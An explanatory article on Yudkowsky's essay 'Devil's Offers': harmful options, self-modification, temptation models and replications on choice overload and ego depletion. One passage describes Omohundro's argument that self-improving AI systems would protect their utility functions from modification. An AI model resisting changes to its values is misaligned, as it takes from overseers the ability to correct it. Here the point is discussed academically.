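# "Devil's Offers": Eliezer Yudkowsky on options that harm those who accept them

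## The post and the novel it starts from

"Devil's Offers" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. He published it on 25 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson, where Yudkowsky was then posting almost every day. The essay argues that an offer of power can harm the person who receives it, and that people would be better off never meeting some temptations. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with self-modification, a deliberate change to one's own mind, including one's desires and judgment. He concludes that a benevolent superintelligence (a machine mind far beyond any human one) may be right not to offer certain choices.

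The post belongs to Fun Theory, a series that Yudkowsky wrote between December 2008 and January 2009 about what would make a far-future life worth living. *Fun Theory*, a page on LessWrong, the community site that later took over his posts, lists the series' questions in a deliberately light tone ("Will we ever run out of fun?") but gives a serious motive for asking them. Critics, including George Orwell, had complained that authors never manage to imagine a utopia anyone would want to live in, and opponents of life extension routinely argue that a very long life would be endlessly boring. On the same day as "Devil's Offers", Yudkowsky published *Harmful Options*, which makes the general claim that an extra option can leave a person worse off even if they never take it. "Devil's Offers" treats the extreme case, in which the option is enormously tempting, the person could not yet have obtained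 it alone, and taking it once may be enough to ruin them.

### Phaethon comes of age

The essay starts from a scene in *The Golden Age*, a novel that John C. Wright published in 2002 as the first part of a trilogy. The novel is set tens of thousands of years from now in the Golden Oecumene, an anarchist society that spans the solar system, where nearly everyone is immortal and immensely rich. In a message to an email list, Broderick (2002) called it "a most provocative libertarian far future". Government has almost vanished, leaving one court that seldom sits and one soldier whom most people have forgotten. Superintelligent machines called Sophotechs do most of the work and control about nine tenths of the wealth. A body called the Hortators tries to keep people's conduct useful to society through persuasion.

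In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, the hero, Phaethon, is about to become an adult, which in his family means taking full command of a Sophotech. He must first pass the Noetic tests. Most of his kin may not take them before their eighties, and most fail the first two times, but his father, Helion, is letting him try five years early. Helion warns him that he will have godlike powers but still "the passions and distempers of a merely human spirit", and that he will face two temptations. One is to remove his human weaknesses by abrupt mental surgery, as the Invariants do, giving up their humanity to escape pain. The other is to indulge those weaknesses, as the Cacophiles do, in a society glad to supply every vice. Nobody will stop him either way, because the society's first law permits anything peaceful, including harming oneself.

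Phaethon answers that he cannot be free to make his own successes unless he is also free to make his own mistakes. Helion objects to the word "mistake". He says that an adult can delete his own memory, judgment or free will in one moment of foolishness or anger, and that others must then watch because no one may cure him by force.

### The argument

Yudkowsky writes loosely and with many asides, but the reasoning comes apart into steps:

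1. A Sophotech will carry out any request that harms only the person who makes it, including a request to alter that person's brain.
2. Some alterations destroy the judgment a person would need in order to regret them. Since the law also bars everyone else from forcing a cure, the damage is permanent.
3. A resident of the Golden Oecumene therefore has to resist at every moment of an endless life. A superintelligence might manage that. A human being, even a hundred-year-old one, may well not, and a person who does manage it may still not want to have to be so strong all the time.
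4. Left to their own abilities, the same people would run much less risk, because they could not perform the surgery. The Sophotechs' help creates most of the danger.
5. Hence the principle that Yudkowsky recalls drawing from the novel: "Offering people powers beyond their own is not always helping them."
6. The usual reassurance, that people can always refuse, is weak, because human choice is fragile and people are bad at estimating the flaws in their own decision-making.
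7. A superintelligence that cares about people may therefore decline to offer some choices.

The argument depends mostly on the demand for lifelong resistance, and a calculation Yudkowsky leaves out shows why the length of the life matters. Suppose a person has a one in ten thousand chance each year of a ruinous lapse, independently of every other year. Over a century, the chance of at least one lapse is about 1 per cent. Over ten thousand years it is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. The person keeps a chance of never lapsing only if the yearly risk falls fast enough that the sum of all the yearly risks stays finite. Growing wiser might reduce the risk that quickly, which is roughly the hope behind Yudkowsky's remedy.

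Yudkowsky responds to the reassurance that people can always refuse by mentioning an acquaintance who drives across the country because flying scares him, although flying is much safer. Driving feels safe because one's own hands are on the steering wheel. One commenter replied that the road statistics include drunk, sleepy and reckless drivers, so a careful driver's risk is much lower than average. That is fair, and the same could hold for temptation, since some people would presumably lapse far less often than others. But this only helps people who can tell whether they are among those who rarely lapse, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can.

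Yudkowsky once held the opposite view. In his "foolish youth" he wanted a benevolent superintelligence to offer people plenty of choices and carry out their requests. He now attributes this to a habit of believing whatever is easy to convince others of, since a strange future sounds less frightening to people who picture themselves in control of it.

### Powers grown, sold and given

Yudkowsky points out that he called the post "Devil's Offers", not "Dangerous Choices". He is not objecting to dangerous powers as such, and he distinguishes three situations.

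Barring people from powers they have grown into is the most intrusive form of protection. Yudkowsky expects that a mind which kept getting smarter at a healthy pace would normally become able to edit its own source code, and could then bliss itself out if it chose to. To prevent that, someone would have to steer the mind's growth off its obvious course or monitor it, and he is reluctant to go that far, writing that protecting people from their own powers "might take some twisting". He considers it "another matter entirely" to hand down a dangerous power from above as an "untimely gift" to someone who could not yet have reached it, and this is the devil's offer in the strict sense. A market in such powers, or a ban on one mind transferring them to another, lies somewhere in between, and he does not take the question further.

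The dividing line is what the person could have done without the giver, but it is hard to draw. Hardly anyone today could make a scalpel or a sleeping pill unaided, so on a strict reading almost every tool is a power beyond its user's own. Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem when he asks, without answering, whether "incremental help along the way" makes people's world incrementally better once they can injure themselves through their own strength.

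Wright's society is an awkward fit for the worst case, too. In Helion's speech, Phaethon will give the commands and society merely supplies what he wants, which looks closer to a market than to a stranger arriving with gifts. Yudkowsky could reply that it makes little difference to a new adult whether the Sophotech offers the surgery or performs it on command, because either way the surgery takes only a moment and the person has learnt nothing in getting to it.

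### The difficulty lock

Yudkowsky would leave dangerous powers in the world but let people reach them only through their own skill and study, a restriction we can call a difficulty lock. People who wanted to edit their neural networks couldn't ask a Sophotech to do it or buy a standard package at the supermarket. They would have to study neuroscience until they could do it with their own hands. Yudkowsky admits that some pleasure centres would be relatively easy to stimulate, so nobody would tell people where those are or sell them a neurosurgery kit.

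The more dangerous an act is, the harder it is to unlock. People must do their own engineering for a dangerous act, and their own science as well for a really dangerous one. A singleton (a single agent with final control over the world) might be justified in prohibiting standardised textbooks in certain fields. People would have to make the discoveries themselves, throw out their own stupid hypotheses and fight their own overconfidence. They would also get the joy of a major discovery, which a textbook spoils.

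At this point Yudkowsky remarks that he is trailing off into plots for science fiction novels, so the textbook ban is probably an illustration and not a policy. He kept the core of the idea, though, in *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, posted on 26 January 2009. There he tells would-be authors of utopias that once people are strong enough to shoot off their own feet unaided, stopping them may be too much interference. The theory is that anyone who can build the gun will know what happens when it fires. "If that's the theory," he writes, "then dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks."

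Yudkowsky prefers a lock to a guardian partly because of another of the laws, which is that the world should run on stable rules that are the same for everyone. Care should go into choosing those rules well at the start instead of into managing individual lives. His model in the post is gravity, which keeps people from floating off into space to die. Nobody complains that gravity is tyranny, and those who work and study hard can still build a spaceship. Wright's characters already have a lock of sorts in the Noetic tests, but passing them opens every power at once. Yudkowsky wants a separate lock on each power, and he wants people to learn what the power does by working to open it.

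Cameron, a commenter on the post, objected to the textbook ban. Cameron argued that textbooks teach people the safe way to do dangerous things, and that without them people must proceed by trial and error and can't even learn from others' mistakes. Cameron asked whether they might at least see the casualty statistics. Yudkowsky called this "a fair enough comment" and explained that his intuition came from AI, where, as he knew it, the naive accomplish nothing and a person has to get pretty far before becoming a danger to anyone. He added that making an AI might not be a strong enough test, but making one without help on a 100 MHz computer with 1 GB of memory probably would be.

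This is a bigger concession than it seems. A difficulty lock protects people only in fields where incompetence is harmless because little happens until the learner understands nearly everything. With explosives, a beginner can do harm much earlier. By Yudkowsky's own account the same is true of brains, since the pleasure centres are the easy part, and in the same reply he describes editing one's own brain as a problem with no prior feedback and no second try. In these fields the protection comes from secrecy, which lasts only until somebody finds, say, the pleasure centres and tells others.

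Another commenter doubted that the lock picks out the right people, writing that the ability to recreate a power from scratch "does not seem a particularly strong clue" that someone would use it well. Someone else added that knowing how to change a brain is easier than knowing how to debug one. Yudkowsky comes closest to answering in his reply to Cameron, where he says the lock should ensure that people who get through it know how dangerous the thing behind it is, though knowing the danger does not make them safe from it.

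One reader offered a better defence, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would need no clues about people because it could disallow every bad choice. But that would destroy the feeling of free will, so the lock is a compromise between danger and freedom. This seems right, but it makes the lock mostly an obstacle. It is the same for everyone and hard enough to keep most people away, and getting past it proves little about fitness to hold the power. It may also shut out people with modest aims. As another commenter noted, someone might need a small boost in intelligence before they could master neuroscience, and the rule would deny them that boost.

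A waiting period might be a less restrictive safeguard. One suggestion in the thread was that people should have to hold to a choice for ten continuous hours, or for a tenth of their life, before it took effect. Even the shorter delay would do a lot to prevent the harm Helion describes, which comes from a single rash moment, and it wouldn't require banning any books. It would do much less for someone who has wanted for years to be rid of all pain and has never understood what else they would lose. Studying neuroscience at length might change that person's mind.

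A trial run is a weaker safeguard than a delay. Yudkowsky worried that people would ignore a warning because they thought they could try a modification for a while and then go back. A commenter explained that a change to what a person wants also changes the standard by which that person would judge the trial.

### An iota of fictional evidence

Yudkowsky introduces the quotation from Wright's novel as "an iota of fictional evidence", a joke at his own expense. In October 2007 he had published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which warns against using stories as evidence. He argued there that storytellers have to choose a single future and fill in every detail. They cannot write "I don't know" or divide probability among several outcomes, and readers then treat the result as though it had happened somewhere, if not on Earth. In "Devil's Offers" he also grants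 that without the flaw in the Golden Oecumene, Wright "would have had no story".

Yudkowsky had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about brain-computer interfaces, someone cited a character of the novelist Vernor Vinge's who had such hardware and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the man did not exist. The most anyone could say was that Vinge chose to depict the character that way, possibly as a forecast, and that choice deserves only the weight of one author's opinion.

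By this standard, the Golden Oecumene is no evidence of how often people with such powers would ruin themselves, because Wright decided how often they do. SF Encyclopedia's *Wright, John C* describes his novels as using space opera to represent complex philosophical arguments, some of them political, which is a reason to suspect that he arranged the society to sharpen a conflict. A commenter on "Devil's Offers" argued that people make knives with hilts, but science fiction tends to leave the hilts off to get the plot going.

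The scene also comes from a book that largely works against Yudkowsky's point. Phaethon discovers that some of his memories are missing, apparently because he removed them himself, and that part of the plot fits the argument reasonably well. But Phaethon dreams of exploring space, and he is held back by a society that values safety and stability above everything else. The reviewer for Strange Horizons, a magazine of speculative fiction, took the title as a hint that the end of a golden age is not necessarily bad. A reader could finish the trilogy convinced that caution is the greater danger.

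A novel can help Fun Theory by letting readers imagine a world in detail. Whether they would want to live there depends partly on what they value, and imagining it can teach them something about that. Someone who recoils from a life of unbroken vigilance has learnt something real, whatever Wright's motives were. The novel is less useful for working out what is at fault. Wright gave the Golden Oecumene both obliging Sophotechs and a law against forced rescue, and Helion's horror depends on the combination, so readers can't tell from the scene which to blame. Yudkowsky blames the Sophotechs' help. One commenter blamed the "daft Prime Directive" and thought it obvious that people should edit a ruined mind back to sanity, by force if necessary. Another recalled that Wright's characters can sign a Werewolf Contract, which appoints a guardian to use force on their behalf.

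## When theory says an extra option can harm

Elementary decision theory seems to imply that an extra option can't harm an agent. Suppose an agent can choose anything from a menu $A$, and each option $x$ has value $u(x)$. The agent picks the best option, so the menu is worth $\max_{x \in A} u(x)$. A larger menu $B$ that adds options to $A$ still contains everything in $A$, so its best option is at least as good. The same holds under uncertainty if we replace $u$ with expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

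In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky accepts that an extra option can't harm an ideal agent, and illustrates this with Newcomb's Problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box B only if it expects the player to take B alone, while an open box A always holds a thousand dollars. A player who must take B alone gets the million. If the rules change to allow taking both boxes, a player who would do so loses the million, because the predictor foresees it, and may wish for the old rule back. Yudkowsky thinks an ideal agent would still take only B, and that regretting the extra option is a sign of a faulty way of choosing. Many decision theorists disagree, since the contents of the boxes are already fixed when the player chooses.

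The result depends on assumptions that often fail for people. Choosing must take no time, effort or money, adding an option must leave the others unchanged, and other people must not react to which options the agent has. The agent must also choose by the same values we use to judge how well it did.

### Harm from options nobody takes

Extra options take effort to consider. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were the winning one. Every further legal move has to be examined and rejected. One reader calculated that choosing among 64 dishes takes six bits of information, or six yes-or-no answers, while a diner who orders last and copies one of four companions needs only two. For a single choice, the extra effort is usually small, and it wouldn't make anyone fear brain surgery.

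Another reader objected that extra options can also harm people who can't tell which ones are worse. If someone must choose blindly between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, adding a third door with another tiger cuts the chance of finding the lady from a half to a third. But this happens only if someone shuffles the doors, because a chooser who knows which door is new can ignore it and keep the old odds. The ideal-agent result still holds as long as the old options remain available and recognisable after the new one is added.

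The philosopher David Velleman (2015), in *Against the Right to Die*, gives the example of a dinner invitation. Someone who receives one can accept or decline, but can no longer stay away without declining. If declining is awkward, the guest may be right to accept and still wish the host had never asked. Asking beforehand whether the guest would like an invitation usually creates the same awkwardness. An offer can also do harm through what it implies. A teacher who offers a student remedial lessons implies that the student is falling behind, and this may destroy the confidence of someone who was doing fine.

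Yudkowsky's example is a computer game with a long, difficult path to the goal and an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and gives the same rewards. Even players who never enter the corridor know, with every alien they shoot, that there was an easier way, so they can no longer play a game in which fighting is the only way through. Readers later gave examples from real games. One played *Skyrim* on high difficulty and found it more satisfying, but felt tempted to lower the setting after every hard battle. Another described the ventilation system in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, which lets players bypass almost every obstacle.

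Yudkowsky imagines a Devil who follows someone around and makes them miserable just by offering wishes, which they always refuse. The Devil must be able to grant the wishes but never has to. The offers would have to be attractive, though. One reader reported enjoying menus full of plainly bad options, because rejecting them felt like choosing well.

An extra option can also harm a person because of how other people react to it. Velleman takes his examples from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining. A union leader whose members will not approve a pay cut has a strong bargaining position, because management gains nothing by pressing for one. If the members authorise a cut, management may hold out for it, and the leader must then choose between the cut and a strike. Even the better of the two may leave the union worse off than if the leader had never had the authority to accept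 a cut.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin collected more cases in *Is more choice better than less?*, an essay first published in 1982. Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, sorts them into seven harms. In one case, robbers have a reason to threaten a bank teller who knows the combination to the safe. The teller may be right to open it at gunpoint, but would still have been better off not knowing how. In another, doctors offer a woman the option of aborting a foetus with Down's syndrome, and other people then hold her responsible for a birth that used to be nobody's decision. An option can also put pressure on people who don't want it once enough others have taken it, as duelling did where it was the normal way to settle a feud. Self-modification could create the same pressure. If most people had removed their capacity for grief,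 someone who kept it might have to explain why.

Such cases show only that more choice is sometimes worse. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice*, argues that these cases give societies no reason to aim for less choice in general. The remedy for a harmful option is to deal with that option and leave the rest alone. Yudkowsky could agree, since he objects only to offers of particular powers.

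### What it costs to resist

The people in these examples choose sensibly and suffer anyway, whereas the main fear in "Devil's Offers" is that someone will choose badly. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Gul and Pesendorfer model both the strain of refusing a temptation and the loss from giving in. In their example, a person in the morning prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger for lunch, but expects to crave the hamburger at lunchtime. The person can choose the restaurant, and therefore the menu, in the morning.

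Two numbers describe each dish. Its commitment value $u$ is what it is worth when nothing else is on the menu, and its temptation value $v$ is its pull at the moment of choice. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

At the table, the person picks the dish with the highest $u + v$, a compromise between judgement and craving. The formula then subtracts the $v$ of the most tempting dish available. When the person picks something less tempting, the gap between the two dishes' values of $v$ is the utility lost to self-control.

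Suppose the good option has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and the tempting one has $u = 4$. Alone on the menu, the good option is worth 10 and the tempting one is worth 4. With both on the menu, the result depends on how strong the temptation is:

| Pull of the tempting option ($v$) | What the person picks | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the good option | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| 5 | the good option | 10 − 5 = 5 |
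| 5.9 | the good option | 10 − 5.9 = 4.1 |
| 8 | the tempting option | 12 − 8 = 4 |

The person gives in once the pull passes 6. Just below that point, someone who resists is barely better off than someone who gives in, because the effort has used up nearly all the benefit. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people strong enough to choose correctly every time may still not want to need that strength.

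The model is less helpful to him when the tempting option is ruinous. If that option's $u$ falls from 4 to −1,000 and its pull stays at 5, resisting still lowers the menu's value by 5, but the person now gives in only if the pull exceeds 1,010. A moderate craving can't lead to ruin in this model because the person still gives full weight to $u$ when choosing from the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a limiting case, overwhelming temptation, in which the person takes whatever has the highest $v$ and uses $u$ only to break ties. In that case, a pull of 5 is more than enough to make the person give in, and the menu is worth −1,000. To fit the model, Helion's "one moment of foolishness or anger" has to be a moment of overwhelming temptation.

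Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting option matters, so adding a hundred weaker temptations makes a strong one no harder to resist. They note that temptation might instead grow with the size of the menu or vary at random, but they leave out these possibilities to stay close to standard theory. Later models relax other parts of the theory. In *Uphill Self-Control* (2009), Noor and Takeoka make each further bit of resistance harder than the last. In their *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (2015), temptation can weaken self-control itself. A person might then refuse an option offered by itself but accept it when more tempting options are also available. In that case, a society that supplies every vice would be more dangerous than any one of those vices alone.

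Theories of temptation also differ on who benefits when a temptation is removed. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime, so taking the hamburger off the menu makes the person unambiguously better off. An older approach, dating to Strotz in 1955, assumes that preferences change between the two times. On this view, removing the hamburger helps the morning self at the expense of the lunchtime self. When temptation is overwhelming, both approaches predict the same behaviour, so observing what people do cannot show which is right.

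### One lapse in a long life

Rare moments of overwhelming temptation could still ruin nearly everyone eventually. If the yearly risk of a lapse is a constant $p$, the chance of at least one lapse in $n$ years is $1 - (1-p)^n$. At 0.1 per cent a year, this chance reaches 63 per cent in 1,000 years, compared with ten thousand years in the earlier example.

This depends on the risk staying constant. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent, ten times higher, but halves every year as the person learns. The chance of ever lapsing cannot exceed the sum of the yearly risks, $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$ per cent, however long the person lives. About half the risk falls in the first year, so a guardian who watched over beginners and then left would prevent most of it.

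Much slower learning would also help a great deal. If the risk in year $k$ is 1 per cent divided by $k$, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so a lapse is certain eventually. But the chance of a lapse is only about 7 per cent over the first 1,000 years, and takes more than $10^{29}$ years to reach a half. Over any lifespan worth planning for, how fast the risk falls at the start matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

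Nobody knows which pattern would hold. People may get better at handling familiar temptations while new ones keep appearing, or their risk may never fall below some small fixed level, which would make eventual harm nearly certain, just as constant risk does. One commenter on "Devil's Offers" expected that in an endless life his rationality would almost certainly drop far below its usual level for some hour, even if he stayed healthy. If that is right, learning alone won't be enough, and people will need protection that still works during such an hour.

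### Offers that change what the taker wants

So far $u$ has stayed fixed, but self-modification can change it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Consider a machine that values only paperclips and expects to make a million of them. Someone offers to turn it into a machine that values only staples and would make a million of those. The machine refuses because it judges the offer by its current values, under which the result is terrible, even though it would rate that result very highly after the change. This is value stability, an agent's tendency to preserve its present values.

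Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. Schelling's bargaining cases suggest one way this could happen. An agent facing blackmail might gain by giving itself a strong aversion to paying, if the blackmailer could see that the change was real.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that abandons a goal never fails in this way, because it no longer has the goal. In a LessWrong post with the same title, Southan adds that an agent who believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to become someone who will bring it about, but that this reason is moral, so the standard argument can't rely on it. The objection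 is persuasive for a goal that lapses. It seems weaker for brain surgery, because the person still has the old goals when ordering it and can foresee that this choice will defeat them.

Commenters on "Devil's Offers" disagreed about how bad a change of values would be. One claimed that it has infinite negative utility, judged by the old values. Another replied with the example of a paperclip machine that comes to value staples as well. If each staple counts for $10^{-100}$ of a paperclip, the change probably has no effect. If each counts for half a paperclip, the machine may make fewer paperclips, but only finitely many fewer. The first commenter then limited the claim to a complete switch of values, arguing that nobody can calculate paperclips in terms of staples. But the old machine can measure its loss in paperclips alone, and if it was going to make a million, it can lose at most a million.

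The finite answer is right, and it means the machine can be bribed to change its goals. If caring a little about staples would lead it to make 1,000 fewer paperclips, it should agree to the change in return for 2,000 extra ones.

### Gandhi's pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) shows where a series of such bargains can lead. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into an unstoppable murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and is then offered the same bargain again.

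Suppose Gandhi decides that he can trust himself down to 95 per cent of his original pacifism, and so plans to take five pills. After taking them, he cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable going down to 90 per cent. If he accepts a further drop of five points each time he reaches his new limit, he will eventually take 100 pills, receive \$100 million and kill everyone in sight.

Each Gandhi in the series judges the next step by his values at the time, just as Omohundro's argument supposes, and together they abandon everything the first one cared about. Value stability therefore protects only an agent that looks ahead. A Gandhi who foresaw the whole series would treat taking the first pill as taking all 100, and would refuse it. But he would also give up \$5 million that he could have taken safely if he had been able to stop.

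Alexander's solution is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that a person commits to in advance and then treats as special. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would later prefer a new fence at 90 per cent, so the solution works only if his earlier commitment still binds him.

In a short story based on the example, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner have the devil make the offers. The first is a trillion dollars for 20 per cent of Gandhi's goodness. The second is only \$100 million for another 20 per cent, and it also turns five strangers into mass murderers. Gandhi notices that he wants to accept, and realises that he could go on accepting worse deals. He takes the second deal, but first asks a student to remind him to refuse any worse one. When the devil offers \$10 million and a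 yacht in return for ten more murderers, Gandhi is tempted, but refuses because the student shakes their head. He admits that he might not have listened if he had lost more of his goodness, so this kind of fence has to be set up early, while the person still has enough good sense to respect it.

### Why people lack this protection

Real people slide in the same way without any pills. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* on a work night, planning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes look harmless, and at 12:10 they look harmless again, until the sun comes up. The passage of time has the same effect as the pill, because the next ten minutes always matter most to him. He does better if, at midnight, he sees the choice as stopping now or probably playing all night.

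An agent of Omohundro's sort would need no such trick, because it has settled values and acts on them. People are weak-willed. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, they can know that an option has a low $u$ and still take it because of its $v$. If the option also changes $u$, they may not regret the mistake afterwards, because they will judge it by the new $u$.

People are also unsure what they value. The paperclip machine can calculate what it would lose if its values changed, but someone who suspects that their present values are partly mistaken can't treat every change to them as a loss, because some changes would be corrections. One commenter on "Devil's Offers" pointed to Orpheus, the richest man in Wright's trilogy, who has altered his brain so that his values and worldview will never shift. The commenter thought him as out of touch with his era as a crusader would be in modern Rome.

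People also want to change some of their values. A smoker may want to lose the desire to smoke, and a bad-tempered parent may want to become patient. Refusing every change would block these along with the ruinous ones, so people have to judge each change separately, often without knowing what else will change with it. Another commenter on the post imagined asking a machine for less aggression and learning that, in their particular mind, aggression was tied to ambition, which was already low. The commenter would have been happy for the machine to refuse and then suggest a subtler change that had the intended effect.

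## What experiments and field data show about temptation and self-binding

In "Harmful Options," Yudkowsky writes that having more options can make people less happy and that resisting temptation uses up mental energy. In "Devil's Offers," he adds that people misjudge the flaws in their own decision-making. Psychologists and economists have tested all three claims, and the third has held up best.

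### Long menus

Yudkowsky attributes the harm of a long menu partly to loss aversion. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, he writes, so someone who orders one dessert from a menu of fourteen has thirteen losses to regret, compared with one on a menu of two. Comparison also makes an option less appealing, as when a luxury car seems slow next to a Ferrari and wasteful next to a Prius. The idea comes from research that the psychologist Barry Schwartz popularised in *The Paradox of Choice*, which Yudkowsky says he hadn't read.

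The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table got a dollar-off coupon. Thirty per cent of those who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw 24. The larger display attracted more shoppers, and some of the extra ones may have been only curious, but that could hardly explain a tenfold gap. In a second experiment, people who picked a chocolate from 30 rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who picked from 6.

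Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe an attempt to repeat the jam study in an upscale German supermarket. It involved 504 people, about twice the original number, and found no harm from the larger display. They then combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in all. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The average effect was $d = 0.02$ (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so on average the longer menus did essentially no harm.

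The results also count against Yudkowsky's explanation. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no steady relationship between the size of the larger menu and the size of the effect, whereas the harm should grow with the menu if every rejected dessert were a small loss. They also found more overload in journal articles than in unpublished manuscripts, which suggests that striking results were more likely to be published.

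An average effect near zero can hide harm in some situations and benefit in others. People who knew what they liked, or knew the product well, did better with more options. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, and they are trying to save effort. Once they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect became significant. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that the effect also varies a lot with what researchers measure, such as satisfaction or regret.

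The largest experiment took place on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product without buying it. Each received a follow-up message recommending one to four products, always starting with the one they had asked about. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, purchases were highest with two products and fell at three and four. Up to 64 per cent of the fall came from shoppers who never clicked on anything. This is strong evidence about sales, but a shopper who ignores a recommendation isn't obviously worse off. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly distinguished being anxious and confused from being worse off overall.

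Having only one option can be worse than having many. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, a 2025 experiment on mental-health exercises, people who could choose from 4 or 16 exercises seemed more likely to do one than people offered a single exercise, and they were happier with their decision.

Someone deciding how to edit their own mind would probably meet at least three of Chernev's conditions for choice overload, since the options would be complex, the decision hard and their preferences unclear. But overloaded shoppers mostly put off choosing, and putting off brain surgery would keep people safe. A confusingly long menu of modifications might therefore do less harm than a short one with a single irresistible item.

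### The refused cookie

Yudkowsky also recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie then did worse on mental tests than people who ate it or never had the chance, though he hedges with "IIRC" (if I recall correctly). He probably meant the first experiment on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next.

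Roy Baumeister and colleagues published that experiment in 1998. They divided 67 students into three groups. One group sat in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies and ate some. They told another group, in the same room, to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. The third group saw no food. All the students then worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the cookie group after about 19 and the third group after about 21. Yudkowsky's version differs in two ways. He describes people who freely declined, whereas the radish eaters were following instructions. And the experiment measured persistence at an impossible task, where giving up early is not clearly a worse performance.

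If depletion were strong, resisting one temptation would make a person more likely to give in to the next, so a society full of the temptations that "Devil's Offers" describes would be especially dangerous. The earlier calculations of lifetime risk did not include this effect, because they treated each year's chance of a lapse as independent of the others.

A 2010 meta-analysis put the average ego-depletion effect at $d = 0.62$, which is fairly large. In 2016, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, reported almost no effect when 23 laboratories ran the same procedure. The theory's defenders blamed the procedure. Discover magazine reported that Baumeister had recommended the task himself but said he was never keen on it. He and Kathleen Vohs later called the choice of "new, mostly untested procedures" foolish, according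 to the magazine. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defender consulted by the organisers recalls that they rejected every procedure he suggested because they wanted something fast. He thinks a fast procedure could not work because depletion is a kind of fatigue and people need time to get tired.

Vohs then led a replication designed to meet such objections, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). The team asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the 36 participating laboratories rated them. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text, under an easy or a demanding rule, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. In the other 16, they wrote a story, with or without a ban on certain letters, and then answered questions that required careful estimation.

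The result was $d = 0.06$, too small to distinguish from zero. The data were four times as likely under no effect as under the moderate effect, centred on 0.30, that the team had specified beforehand. Under rules set in advance, the team excluded 30 per cent of the 3,531 participants, often for making too many errors on the letter task. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08. The effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, which gives the defenders' complaint some support.

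Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, tested that complaint by making the first task much harder. Participants had to look away from targets that suddenly appeared on a screen for 30 to 40 minutes, then respond to some signals and hold back on others in a second task. This time the effect was clear, and it was similar across all 14 samples.

The last column of the table shows each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group does worse than one from the comparison group, assuming that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

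| Replication | Participants | First task | Effect ($d$) | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 2,141 | short computer task | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 before exclusions | letter or writing task | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | 30–40 minutes of looking away from targets | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59–60% |

Refusing a cookie therefore probably has no noticeable effect on what a person does next, but half an hour or more of hard concentration probably does. It is less clear whether that effect reflects a special resource for self-control or just ordinary tiredness. These experiments also measure only what happens after the effort. Resisting could still be a considerable strain at the time, and Gul and Pesendorfer's model subtracts that strain from the value of a menu.

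### Foreseeing one's own lapses

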